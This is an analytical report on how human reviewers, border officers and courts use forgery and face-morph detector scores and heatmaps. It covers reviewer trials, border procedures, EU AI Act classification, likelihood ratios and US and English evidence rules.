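No published trial seems to have compared document reviewers' work with and without highlighted regions on the same kind of files. A search of arXiv and the open web for trials on document reviewers, on receipts and on journalists using forensic heatmaps found one on news photos and none on documents. The search did not specifically target studies of bank fraud teams, identity-check staff or signature examiners, so a trial may exist in those fields. Das and colleagues' survey of identity-document forgery covers 53 publications. Its selection criteria list detectors, forensic methods, datasets, attacks and security analyses, but have no category for tests of human reviewers.

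Researchers sometimes ask people to rate maps instead. For *VizDefender* (2025), a system that detects tampering in charts, 30 people rated how accurately four methods had marked the altered area. They saw the original chart beside the altered one, so they already knew what had been changed, which a reviewer has to work out.

Only the second part of the work by Katsaounidou and colleagues reports a trial with numbers. Five journalists and five image specialists judged eight photos, learned to use a set of forensic filters, and judged the same photos again with the resulting heatmaps. The filters use no trained detector and give no verdict. One filter recompresses the photo at a range of quality levels and subtracts each result from the original. A region pasted in from another photo may stand out because it was previously compressed differently.

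The experts went from 46 right answers out of 80 to 61. They corrected 22 wrong answers and spoiled 7 right ones. The researchers then put the photos online, together with 200 photos of faces, for 301 people who had only help pages to guide them. Overall accuracy fell from 55.5% to 51.3%. The published figures for the faces, half of which were genuine, allow a separate calculation for real and fake ones:

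| Judged correctly | Before the heatmaps | With the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, genuine photos | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Experts, altered photos | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Online group, genuine faces | 84% | 71% |
| Online group, altered faces | 55% | 55% |

The online group caught no more of the altered faces and mistook many more genuine ones for fakes. Every photo has some uneven noise and compression, so every heatmap has bright areas, which will alarm somebody who doesn't know what a genuine photo's heatmap looks like. The experts improved on both altered and genuine photos. On one genuine photo, four of them changed their answer from "fake" to "real" after the filters showed no clear trace of tampering. But two of the ten changed their answer to "fake" on a genuine photo that all ten had accepted.

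Katsaounidou and colleagues attribute the difference to guidance. This is plausible, and a few online sessions with live support gave results closer to the experts'. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to guided and unguided groups, or include a group that simply looked at the photos twice. A researcher was also beside the experts and may have influenced their answers. Ten people and eight photos are too few to settle much.

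If training does matter, it may not need to be elaborate. *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media* reports a randomised experiment in which telling people whether they had been right improved their detection of manipulated images, and adding teaching material brought no significant further gain. Ordinary casework seldom provides such feedback, but an agency could give it using documents it already knows to be genuine or forged.

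### A date can be looked up

Maps may work better on documents than they have on faces because an officer can check a flagged field against other records. If the map marks the date of birth on an identity card in red, she can compare the date with the chip, an earlier application or the birth register, even if she sees nothing wrong with the printing. If they differ, she has a reason she can write down, and if they agree, the flag is more likely to be false. If the map marks a cheek in red, she can look at it more closely, but no register records how smooth it should be. A trusted photo can help her check a scar, but it is much less useful for checking skin texture.

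Maps can also add more on documents than on faces. The people in Boyd and colleagues' experiment already concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth, which the maps also tended to highlight. A package of 45 loan files has no such obvious place to look and too many fields to verify one by one. A system that marks a field, as FLiD does, or prints the expected value beside the observed one, as TrustPaper does, can show the caseworker what to verify by phone.

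This argument has not been tested, and it could fail in several ways. The second source may be wrong too, if a forger has changed every copy of a number or used a false birth certificate to obtain a genuine passport. Ren and colleagues point out that agreement between documents can't prove that the issuer produced them, and that honest applicants have several accounts and change address. Sometimes the caseworker has no register to consult, or no time to consult it. The map may also mark the wrong field. A caseworker who checks a red date, finds it correct and approves the file may never look at the altered name, just as the people who found the cat never looked at the cushions.

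### A trial that would test it

Ren and colleagues suggest giving the same packages to many more reviewers, mixing in genuine files, and recording what the reviewers do and when they contact an issuer. The proposed study would need two additions to test the argument about checkable fields.

A first experiment would divide working caseworkers at random into three groups. One group would see only the suspicion score, and another would see the score and a map that marks a field. The third would see the score and a map that marks a random field, to test whether any red box makes people read more carefully. The detector's mistakes should include marks on the wrong field as well as false alarms and misses.

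The second is to let reviewers open an independent record for half the files and withhold it for the rest. Both halves should contain the same edits, so that some reviewers see an altered date of birth with the record and others see the same alteration without it. Otherwise the trial would repeat the problem in the loan study, where the available clues depended on the type of document.

The researchers would count both kinds of error and check each reason against the known edit. If the argument is right, the correct map should help more when the record is available. The researchers would therefore take each reviewer's accuracy on files with the record, subtract her accuracy on files without it, and compare that difference between groups. If the difference varies by about 20 percentage points between reviewers and the map raises it by 10, the rule of thumb used earlier for Brna's experiment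 gives 16 × (20 / 10)², or 64 people per group. That is 192 caseworkers in all, which is a lot for one lender but not for a national passport office. If the map helps equally with and without the record, being able to look up the date isn't what makes it useful.

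## At the border: seconds, queues and second checks

A border guard can compare the document photo with the traveller's face. Godage and colleagues measured how well people spot morphs when they have a second photo to compare. They recruited 469 professionals, mostly government employees from more than 40 countries, and 103 students. The test had 400 pairs of photos. One photo in each pair was a trusted capture, often from a real airport gate, and the observer decided whether the other was genuine or a morph. Observers could zoom in, take breaks and spend as long as they liked, so their task was much easier than that of a guard at a booth.

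Accuracy here is the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of genuine photos passed, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the professionals also judged 180 photos with nothing to compare them with.

| Observers (number in the first test) | Accuracy with a trusted photo | Accuracy with one photo |
|---|---|---|
| Border guards (30) | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa caseworkers (150) | 63.5% | 56.7% |
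| Document examiners, first line (38) | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Document examiners, second line (40) | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line (30) | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Face comparison experts (44) | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Students (103) | 56.9% | Not tested |

The border guards' figures come from only 30 people, and the paper prints the same two numbers for its "Other" category, which may be a copying error.

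Observers with a single photo averaged 59%, and nobody scored above 85%. They called 60% of genuine photos morphs when the researchers had printed and rescanned them, compared with 45% of genuine digital photos. A passport office that accepts printed photos should therefore expect its staff to suspect many honest applicants.

Experience made little difference. With a trusted photo, people with more than five years of training in face comparison scored 62.5%, about the same as people with none. Training in document examination had no significant effect either. Face comparison experts did significantly better than the other professions, but scores varied far more between individuals than between professions. Twelve of the 44 experts scored above 90%, while about a quarter of the caseworkers scored below 50%.

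Retouching the morphs didn't make them harder to catch. Observers missed 39% of the unretouched digital morphs and 35% of those that specialists had retouched. So people apparently made little use of the doubled irises and smeared lips in the unretouched images. A map that highlighted such flaws might help people catch careless morphs, but it would have little to mark on well-retouched ones.

Researchers at a morphing workshop in May 2026 were similarly pessimistic about training. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, the psychologist David Robertson reported that untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as matches, and that explaining morphs to them improved this by only 10%. He said other studies had found that professional identity checkers did no better, and suggested putting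 "super-recognisers", people with a natural talent for unfamiliar faces, at the front of the line.

The face comparison experts' results suggest that some professionals do have an advantage. Super-recognisers plausibly have one too, but there is little evidence for it. Godage and colleagues had 23 of them among their observers but left their results for a later paper. A talent for matching faces may also be less useful against a morph, because a morph does resemble the traveller.

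### What happens when morphs are rare

Observers in an experiment know they will see many morphs. If one passport photo in 10,000 were a morph and each traveller took 70 seconds to check, a guard working eight-hour shifts without a break would see one about every 24 shifts, and she would probably never find out.

This makes her more reluctant to suspect anyone, as volunteers were in the earlier experiments, and gives her no practice. In a random sample of Godage and colleagues' observers, accuracy with a trusted photo rose from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last hundred. They saw many morphs and could check their score after each hundred pairs. An agency could provide similar practice and feedback through regular short tests on known morphs and genuine photos.

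Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how many more morphs guards miss when they are reluctant to suspect travellers. On the digital pairs, the average observer caught 61% of morphs and wrongly suspected 37% of genuine photos, which corresponds to a d′ (a measure of the ability to tell the two apart) of about 0.6. No border could operate with guards who suspected 37% of travellers. A guard with the same d′ who suspected only 1% of genuine photos would catch about 4% of morphs. A face comparison expert, with a d′ of about 1.2, would catch about 13% at the same rate of false suspicion.

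The leading differential detector described earlier catches about 72% at the same false alarm rate. A detector doesn't have to be very good to be better than an unaided guard, though it may do worse on an agency's own photos than in the tests.

### At the automated gate

Many travellers first go through an automated gate, which reads the passport, photographs the traveller and compares the two faces. If the gate has a morph detector, it can also check whether the passport photo is a blend of faces.

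Morph detectors either examine a single image or compare it with a trusted photo, which is called differential detection. NIST gave the best results for both types in August 2025, when it announced Ngan and Grother's guide. With one genuine photo in a hundred falsely flagged, single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, but well below 40% of morphs made with unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors caught 72% to 90% across different morphing programs. The gate can use a differential detector because it has just taken a trusted photo.

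Nobody at the gate reads an explanation, so a risk map is useless there. The gate sends any traveller whose suspicion score crosses a threshold to an officer. At an airport with 20,000 arrivals a day, a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 200 wrongly flagged travellers. If each took an officer ten minutes, the checks would fill more than four full shifts. NIST has argued that a detector with almost no false alarms would be worth having even if it missed many morphs.

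Ngan and Grother describe two ways to limit the extra rejections. An agency could make face matching slightly less strict so that the gate turns away fewer genuine travellers overall, but this would also let more impostors through. Or it could skip morph detection for passports from countries where officials take the photo themselves. The second option seems better if the agency correctly identifies those countries and none of their older passports with applicants' own photos are still in use.

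The gate can also take more pictures. Biometric Update describes research on using short videos from automated gates, so the software can give less weight to blurred or badly lit frames. Some travellers whose first photo was poor might then not be sent to the officer.

Agencies can start using detectors without stopping travellers. At the same workshop, Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running them "behind the scenes" and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, Biometric Update reports. An agency would learn how often its detector flags genuine travellers, without delaying any of them. It might also get a first estimate of how common morphs are, although the estimate would leave out any the detector missed.

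### At the first-line booth

When the system flags a traveller, the officer at the booth has a queue waiting. She can use an instruction and perhaps one thing to look at, such as "Possible morph. Compare the mouth", with the two photos side by side. She can't do much with a score of 0.83, and she has no time to work out whether a red patch comes from an attribution map or a localisation map.

The display should also warn her that seeing nothing wrong with the mouth is weak evidence that the photo is genuine, because a forger may have retouched it. Officers who clear every flag they can't confirm by eye will let the best morphs through. The officer can still deal with simple causes, such as the traveller turning away during the live photo, by retaking that photo and repeating the comparison. If the flag remains, Ngan and Grother advise a secondary inspection where possible.

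Most referred travellers will be innocent, and the officer should treat them that way. The officer can say "We need to take another photo", which is true and doesn't accuse anyone. If the repeat photo resolves a false alarm, the traveller is delayed by perhaps a minute. If it doesn't, the traveller goes to the second line and may miss a connection.

### In the second-line office

The second-line officer has time to examine a map or a written reason and can check it against new evidence. When a differential detector raises a flag, Ngan and Grother's procedure starts with a visual inspection. The officer looks for traces of blending, then for features such as moles or ear shapes that differ between the photos. She can also run a single-image detector. When she repeats the comparison with a new photo, she also reruns the original comparison, in case the booth and the office use different versions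 of the software.

Three face-matching scores can help her work out what caused the flag. Suppose photos of the same person usually score above 0.80:

| Photos compared | A poor photo at the booth | A morph in the passport |
|---|---|---|
| Passport photo and booth photo | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Passport photo and new photo | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Booth photo and new photo | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first case, the better photo raises the score to a normal level, so the passport photo was probably fine. In the second, the score stays low although the two live photos match well. Ngan and Grother say this may be evidence of a morph if the passport is much less than ten years old. With an older passport, ageing could produce the same pattern.

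Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images. Officials usually collect these in person, so a forger has less chance to manipulate them. If the passport belongs to an accomplice, the traveller's fingerprints won't match, which gives the officer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of facial details. If they match, the traveller is very probably the person who applied for the passport, though that person may still have submitted a morphed photo so that someone else could use it.

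Researchers at the workshop presented "demorphing", another form of explanation that may eventually suit this office. It uses the live photo to reconstruct the other person in the blend, and an officer could compare the result with photos of known associates. But the software could presumably produce a convincing face from a genuine passport photo too, so the agency would need to test it on false alarms.

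When the officer clears the traveller, she should record why. The photo in a passport stays the same for up to ten years, and a single-image detector will give it much the same score at every crossing. Without a record, somebody who travels often could face the same false alarm a dozen times.

### Which cases to give to a person

An agency could reduce the number of checks by using people only where they are likely to change the result. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary from an EU-funded border research project, describes a system that follows the algorithm when it is highly confident, because a person adds little, and uses a person's judgement when the algorithm is uncertain, because it then adds useful information. The summary reports that such combinations can outperform a person or an algorithm alone, but gives no figures.

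Godage and colleagues' results can show why this should work. Their average observer called 61% of morphs and 37% of genuine photos "morph" in the digital pairs. Hearing "morph" from her therefore multiplies the odds of a morph by 61/37, or about 1.7. Hearing "genuine" multiplies them by 39/63, or about 0.6. If her errors are independent of the detector's, her opinion changes a calibrated probability like this:

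| Detector's probability of a morph | After she answers "morph" | After she answers "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 63% | 38% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 98.4% |

Her answer moves the case across the 50% mark only in the middle row. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since photos that confuse the detector may also confuse her.

At a border, however, even a flagged photo rarely has close to a 50% chance of being a morph. In the earlier example, if the average observer agrees with a flag, the chance rises only from about one in 140 to about one in 84. Her opinion of the same two photos can't settle the case, but a fingerprint or an earlier passport photo might. Agencies should therefore send cases to people who can obtain new evidence, not just to another observer.

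The detector's confidence also has to be justified. Detectors often give low scores to forgeries from unfamiliar software, so a new kind of morph could be passed with high confidence and never be checked by a person. Sending a small random sample of unflagged travellers to second-line officers would provide some protection, and would also keep those officers from seeing only flagged travellers.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

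The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for how people use some of these systems. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it, such as a border agency. The EINSTEIN Consortium notes that biometric identification at borders counts as high-risk. Whether a morph detector does too depends on what the agency uses it for.

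Two entries in *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, have relevant exceptions. The entry on recognising or identifying people at borders excludes "the verification of travel documents". The entry on remote biometric identification, which searches for a person in a database, excludes one-to-one verification done solely to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's page of worked examples, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, explicitly puts morph detection in travel-document checks outside the border entry. But the same kind of detector is high-risk when an authority uses it to examine an application for a visa, a residence permit or asylum.

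| Use | Treatment in Annex III |
|---|---|
| Checking a passport photo for morphing at the border | Outside the border entry (point 7(d)) |
| Matching a traveller to one passport photo, solely to confirm identity | Outside the remote identification entry (point 1(a)) |
| Checking documents in a visa, residence or asylum application | High-risk (point 7(c)) |
| Scoring the risk that a particular traveller poses | High-risk (point 7(b)) |
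| Detecting financial fraud in a loan application | Outside the creditworthiness entry (point 5(b)) |
| Helping a judge research and interpret facts and law | High-risk (point 8(a)) |

The line between a suspicious document and a risky person could cause disputes. The Commission's examples treat software as high-risk if it scores travellers on their history and travel patterns to help guards choose whom to refer to the second line. Guards also refer people there after a morph flag. The Commission doesn't treat software that flags a stolen vehicle as assessing its passengers, even if guards then check them. By analogy, a flag about a photo should not fall into that high-risk category, but it probably would if an agency fed the flag into a personal risk score.

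The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set out its interpretation more fully. If they conflict, the text of the Act matters more than examples or draft guidelines. Annex III has no entry that clearly covers a passport office checking its own citizens' applications, although morphs get into genuine passports at that stage.

### What people must be told

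Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but it doesn't require a risk map. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limitations, so a visa office buying a morph detector should learn what its score means and how it performs on unfamiliar morphs.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to deliver a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

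Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, given how poorly warnings worked in the face-matching experiments. An agency would do better to change the procedure, for example by recording the officer's own answer before showing her the score. She also needs time to disagree. If she must justify every override to her supervisor while a queue waits, she may rarely override a flag, even when she has the legal power to do so.

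Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply to border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and it wouldn't normally apply to a morph detector anyway.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, so a heatmap by itself wouldn't be enough. A refused visa applicant might be told that software flagged the photo, that a caseworker compared it with two earlier photos, and which differences led to the refusal.

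EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A traveller stopped because of a travel-document check generally can't use it, because that check isn't classed as high-risk. If officers refuse her entry, she has to rely on the reasons given on the refusal form.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set 2 December 2027 as the start date for the requirements on Annex III systems, including Articles 13 and 14. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A visa office could therefore install a detector in 2027 and have until August 2030 to meet the requirements.

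The amendments didn't postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027. If an applicant is refused a visa before then and asks for an explanation, the authority might reply that the system isn't legally high-risk yet.

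## In court: what a judge can do with a score

Suppose prosecutors charge the traveller from the airport booth with using a passport that has a morphed photo. The court has more time than the officer had, and it can hear from image examiners, the passport office and the traveller herself. Her lawyers can challenge the detector's results and call their own expert. The officer needed only a reason for a further check, but a judge who decides the case has to determine what happened and give reasons that a higher court can review.

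Even if the photo is certainly a morph, that also doesn't show who made it or whether the traveller knew it was one.

### What a flag adds to the other evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | forged) / P(finding | genuine)

Take the detector that catches 90% of forgeries and falsely flags 1% of genuine items. The likelihood ratio of its flag is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag is 90 times as probable if the photo is forged as it is if the photo is genuine. To work out how probable a forgery is, the court also needs the odds before the flag. The odds form of Bayes' rule combines the two:

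odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

| Chance of forgery before the flag | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of forgery after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 90 to 999 | 8% |
| One in ten | 1 to 9 | 90 to 9 | 91% |
| Even | 1 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The top row shows the border queue from the earlier example. At a trial, the starting odds depend on the other evidence. If the passport office has found that the applicant's fingerprints match somebody else's, the odds may be even or higher before the court considers the detector's score.

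A prosecutor might say, "The detector flags only 1% of genuine photos, so there is only a 1% chance that this photo is genuine." This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that a genuine photo is flagged with the chance that a flagged photo is genuine. In the top row, the second chance is 92%. Even so, the flag raises the chance of forgery from one in 1,000 to one in 12, which could matter a lot alongside other evidence. The defence can make the opposite mistake by calling the flag worthless because the detector would flag about a thousand honest travellers in 100,000. Aitken and Taroni, in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, a primer for legal professionals, warn that lawyers, judges, jurors and even forensic scientists don't always handle probability competently.

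An expert can also easily count the same flag twice. If the expert starts from 8% because the traveller was flagged at the border, that figure already includes the flag. Multiplying the odds by 90 again would raise the figure to 89% with no new evidence.

A second detector raises a similar problem. If its errors are independent of the first one's, two flags have a combined ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100. If both detectors were trained on the same photos and make the same mistakes, the second flag adds nothing and the ratio is still 90. Detectors may also give conflicting results. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is ‘challenging’* (2026) describes a system for courts that combines the votes of several algorithms on whether an item is AI-generated. Maura Grossman, who co-directs the project, had tried it twice in real-life situations, and both times the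 algorithms' results differed too much to be helpful.

### From a score to a ratio, and from a ratio to words

The ratio of 90 applies to flags in general, meaning any score above the threshold of 0.80. The traveller's photo scored 0.83, which is only just above it. To find the ratio for a particular score, an examiner can run the detector on reference images whose status is known and compare how often forged and genuine ones get similar scores. With invented figures for 1,000 images of each kind, the result might look like this:

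| Score | Forged images | Genuine images | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.85 | 870 | 5 | 174 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 990 | 0.1 |

The first two rows together give the familiar 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90. But the ratio for a score of 0.83 is only 6, so a court that was told 90 would overvalue the score fifteenfold. The ratio of 6 is also uncertain, because it rests on five genuine photos. With two genuine photos in that band it would be 15, and with ten it would be 3.

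Forensic scientists often fit a smooth curve instead of counting images in bands. They can, for example, calibrate the scores on the reference images, convert each calibrated score to odds, and divide those odds by the odds of forgery in the reference set. This is how a score of 0.9 gave a factor of 9 in the earlier example.

The reference images have to resemble the one in dispute. Suppose the court has only a copy sent through a messaging app, and the detector flags 10% of genuine photos sent that way. Even if it still catches 90% of forgeries, its flag has a ratio of 9 instead of 90. The reference images also have to fit the other side's explanation. If the traveller says that a studio retouched her photo, the examiner needs to know how the detector scores genuine photos that studios have retouched.

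Many forensic scientists then translate the ratio into words. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) gives this example of a verbal scale in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 to 10 | Weak |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
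| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

The traveller's score of 0.83 would be "weak support" for a morph, and a flag with a ratio of 90 would be "moderate support". These terms describe how strongly the finding supports a morph, so it is a mistake to read them as the probability of a morph. The flag's "moderate support" raises a 50% chance to 99%, while "strong support", with a ratio of 5,000, raises a one-in-a-million chance to only 0.5%.

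### How judges and jurors understand ratios

Researchers gave fictitious forensic reports to criminal judges, defence lawyers and forensic professionals. The judges and lawyers understood likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because of the prosecutor's fallacy, while the forensic professionals did much better. A judge may therefore not notice when an expert witness words the ratio badly.

Most other experiments have tested students and online volunteers as mock jurors, and they suggest that people can also give a ratio too little weight. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) had 494 people read a summary of a larceny trial in which an expert gave evidence of low, moderate or high strength, in words or in numbers. In this experiment and a second one, people changed their beliefs much less than Bayes' rule requires. After reading that the evidence weakly supported guilt, people tended to move in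 the wrong direction and think guilt less likely than before, especially when the expert had used words.

This "weak evidence effect" could easily change how a juror judges the traveller's photo. A ratio of 6 should raise her estimate of the chance of forgery from 50% to 86%, but if she hears "weak support", she may conclude that the prosecution has nothing better and lower her estimate. In a later experiment, 404 people read about a burglary trial in which the expert gave the evidence as a number, a phrase, a table or a visual scale. The people given numbers changed their beliefs in the way closest to what the expert intended.

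But numbers don't work equally well for every kind of evidence. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, asked 541 online participants to consider a DNA or shoeprint comparison. The expert gave its strength as a likelihood ratio, a verbal equivalent, or a random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person or shoe would match. Verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but reflected the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a random match probability.

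A detector's false alarm rate is its closest equivalent to a random match probability. Jurors may find "it flags 1% of genuine photos" easier to use than "the ratio is 90", though the false alarm rate also invites the prosecutor's fallacy. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* gives some support to this approach. In its first experiment, with 738 participants, people distinguished strong from weak evidence better when given information about performance and error rates than when given a likelihood ratio.

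Words alone look like the worst option. In *Perception problems of the verbal scale*, 400 volunteers rated the strength of phrases from the scale in extracts from supposed expert statements, and their ratings showed serious misunderstandings. But a review of research on likelihood ratios concluded that existing studies can't establish which presentation people understand best. An expert could reasonably give the error rates and the ratio, then show what the ratio would mean for several starting odds, as in the first table of this section. This would also make clear that the court decides the starting odds.

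No published experiment appears to have shown judges or mock jurors a detector's score, a risk map or an AI-written reason for suspecting an image. The difference between DNA and shoeprints is a good reason not to predict their response from other forensic evidence. The face experiments are also a poor guide, because volunteers judged each image alone and in seconds, with nobody arguing that the map was wrong. A mock trial could test this directly by giving every participant the same case, some with a score alone and some with a map that marks either the real edit or a harmless area. Researchers could then see whether cross-examination about a map that marks the wrong area makes participants give it less weight.

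### Getting the detector's result into evidence

One suspicious photo can lead to two legal disputes. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, Grossman and Grimm (2025) distinguish between evidence that everyone knows is AI-generated and evidence that may secretly be AI-generated. A detector's report is the first kind, and the photo it examined may be the second. US federal courts apply different rules to each.

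The main test for the report is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony. The party that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Good average accuracy doesn't satisfy the last requirement, because a detector that works well on digital portraits may be unreliable on a printed and rescanned passport photo.

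Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies, for example if the border officer just tells the court that her screen showed 0.83. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. He writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents this.

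Federal rule-makers proposed Rule 707 to close the gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. According to Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, rewrote the rule in May 2026 but decided not to publish the new version for comment because it wanted to hear from technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the AI rules project.

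The redraft is still a useful guide to what a careful judge might ask. Under it, an expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying draft note, judges should consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it.

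According to the note, a court should usually reject the output of a process that nobody can explain. But an expert can overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. So a detector could pass this test without a risk map, and even a very attractive map might not be enough. A party that wants to use a detector in court would probably do better to spend money on testing it with the right kind of photo than on a map.

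Bellin prefers to use the rules on hearsay instead, meaning statements that people make outside court. The committee doubts that these rules fit AI output. Courts distrust hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, and Furman points out that an AI process can't be cross-examined at all. That concern seems strongest when the AI gives written reasons. If an examiner reports a "double edge" on the lip, a lawyer can ask the examiner to point to it, but the lawyer can't question a model that wrote the same words.

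English criminal courts have no special rule for this kind of AI evidence. They ask whether the expert's opinion has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider factors including the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty in the results. The Court of Appeal has also been wary of likelihood ratios. In *R v T* (2010), it quashed a conviction in which an expert had calculated one for a shoeprint but reported it only as a verbal phrase. The court objected that the calculation lacked a firm statistical basis and that the expert hadn't disclosed it in the report.

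A morph detector tested on thousands of suitable photos would have a firmer basis than that shoeprint calculation, but an expert who wrote "moderate support" without mentioning the detector would still invite the same complaint. Courts are starting to ask experts to be open about such tools. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports an instruction from November 2026 that follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body on civil courts.

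### Disputes about whether an image is genuine

Recent decisions mostly concern parties who said that an image might be fake but had no evidence of it. In *State v. Amyda*, the defendant argued that a video of a sexual assault could be a deepfake. Police had never found the device that recorded it. Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the use of the video because the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence had offered examples of deepfake technology, but nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video.

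An Ontario court took a similar view of police body-camera footage in *R. v. Medow* (2025). Lee (2026) discusses the case in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. In its guidance, the Council warns judges about fabricated evidence and about the "liar's dividend", which means that people can easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake once everybody knows about deepfakes.

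Neither ruling decided whether a court should accept a detector's score or map, and published rulings on that question from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In September 2026, a jury acquitted the defendant in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) links the verdict to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated.

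Under US federal rules, a party offering a photo needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is genuine. Furman's committee has a working draft of another rule, 901(c), that would require more in some cases. Someone who says that generative AI fabricated an item would have to offer enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

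The draft wouldn't affect the traveller's trial, because the prosecution offers her photo to prove that it is fake. It could matter if a borrower offered a payslip as genuine and the bank said that AI had produced it. A detector's flag might be enough to start the inquiry, depending on its ratio and the other evidence. With a ratio of 90, the flag makes forgery more likely than not if the chance of forgery was above about 1% before the flag. With a ratio of 6, that chance has to be above about 14%.

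*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support a challenge. The list includes odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held the item, but not a detector's score. Most of these facts concern the file's history, which the other party can check and dispute without understanding a neural network.

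The committee hasn't adopted this draft either, partly because such disputes still seem rare. Brinsa reports that of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 had seen a party challenge a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to an indictment, and nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed them. Starling Lab (2026) summarises a talk arguing that courts already have the tools they need.

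### What a party needs in order to contest a map

If the prosecution shows the court a red patch over the mouth, the defence can't do much with a printout. Its expert needs to be able to reproduce the patch and see what changes it:

| What the defence needs | What its expert can check |
|---|---|
| The original file, and the exact copy that the detector analysed | Whether compression, cropping or rescanning raised the score |
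| The versions of the detector and the map software | Whether the same photo gives the same result, and whether an update changes it |
| The settings, including the threshold, map method, colour scale and cut-off | Whether the patch disappears on a fixed colour scale or with another method |
| Error rates on similar images, with the number tested | Whether the claimed likelihood ratio applies to this photo |
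| A log of every run | Whether the examiner tried other detectors or settings and left out the results |

The log matters because an examiner could run several detectors and report only the one that raised a flag. Suppose there are five, and each falsely flags 1% of genuine photos. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag about 4.9% of genuine photos. Even if the five together catch every forgery, the finding "at least one detector flagged it" has a ratio of only about 20. A court that saw only the one report would think the ratio was 90.

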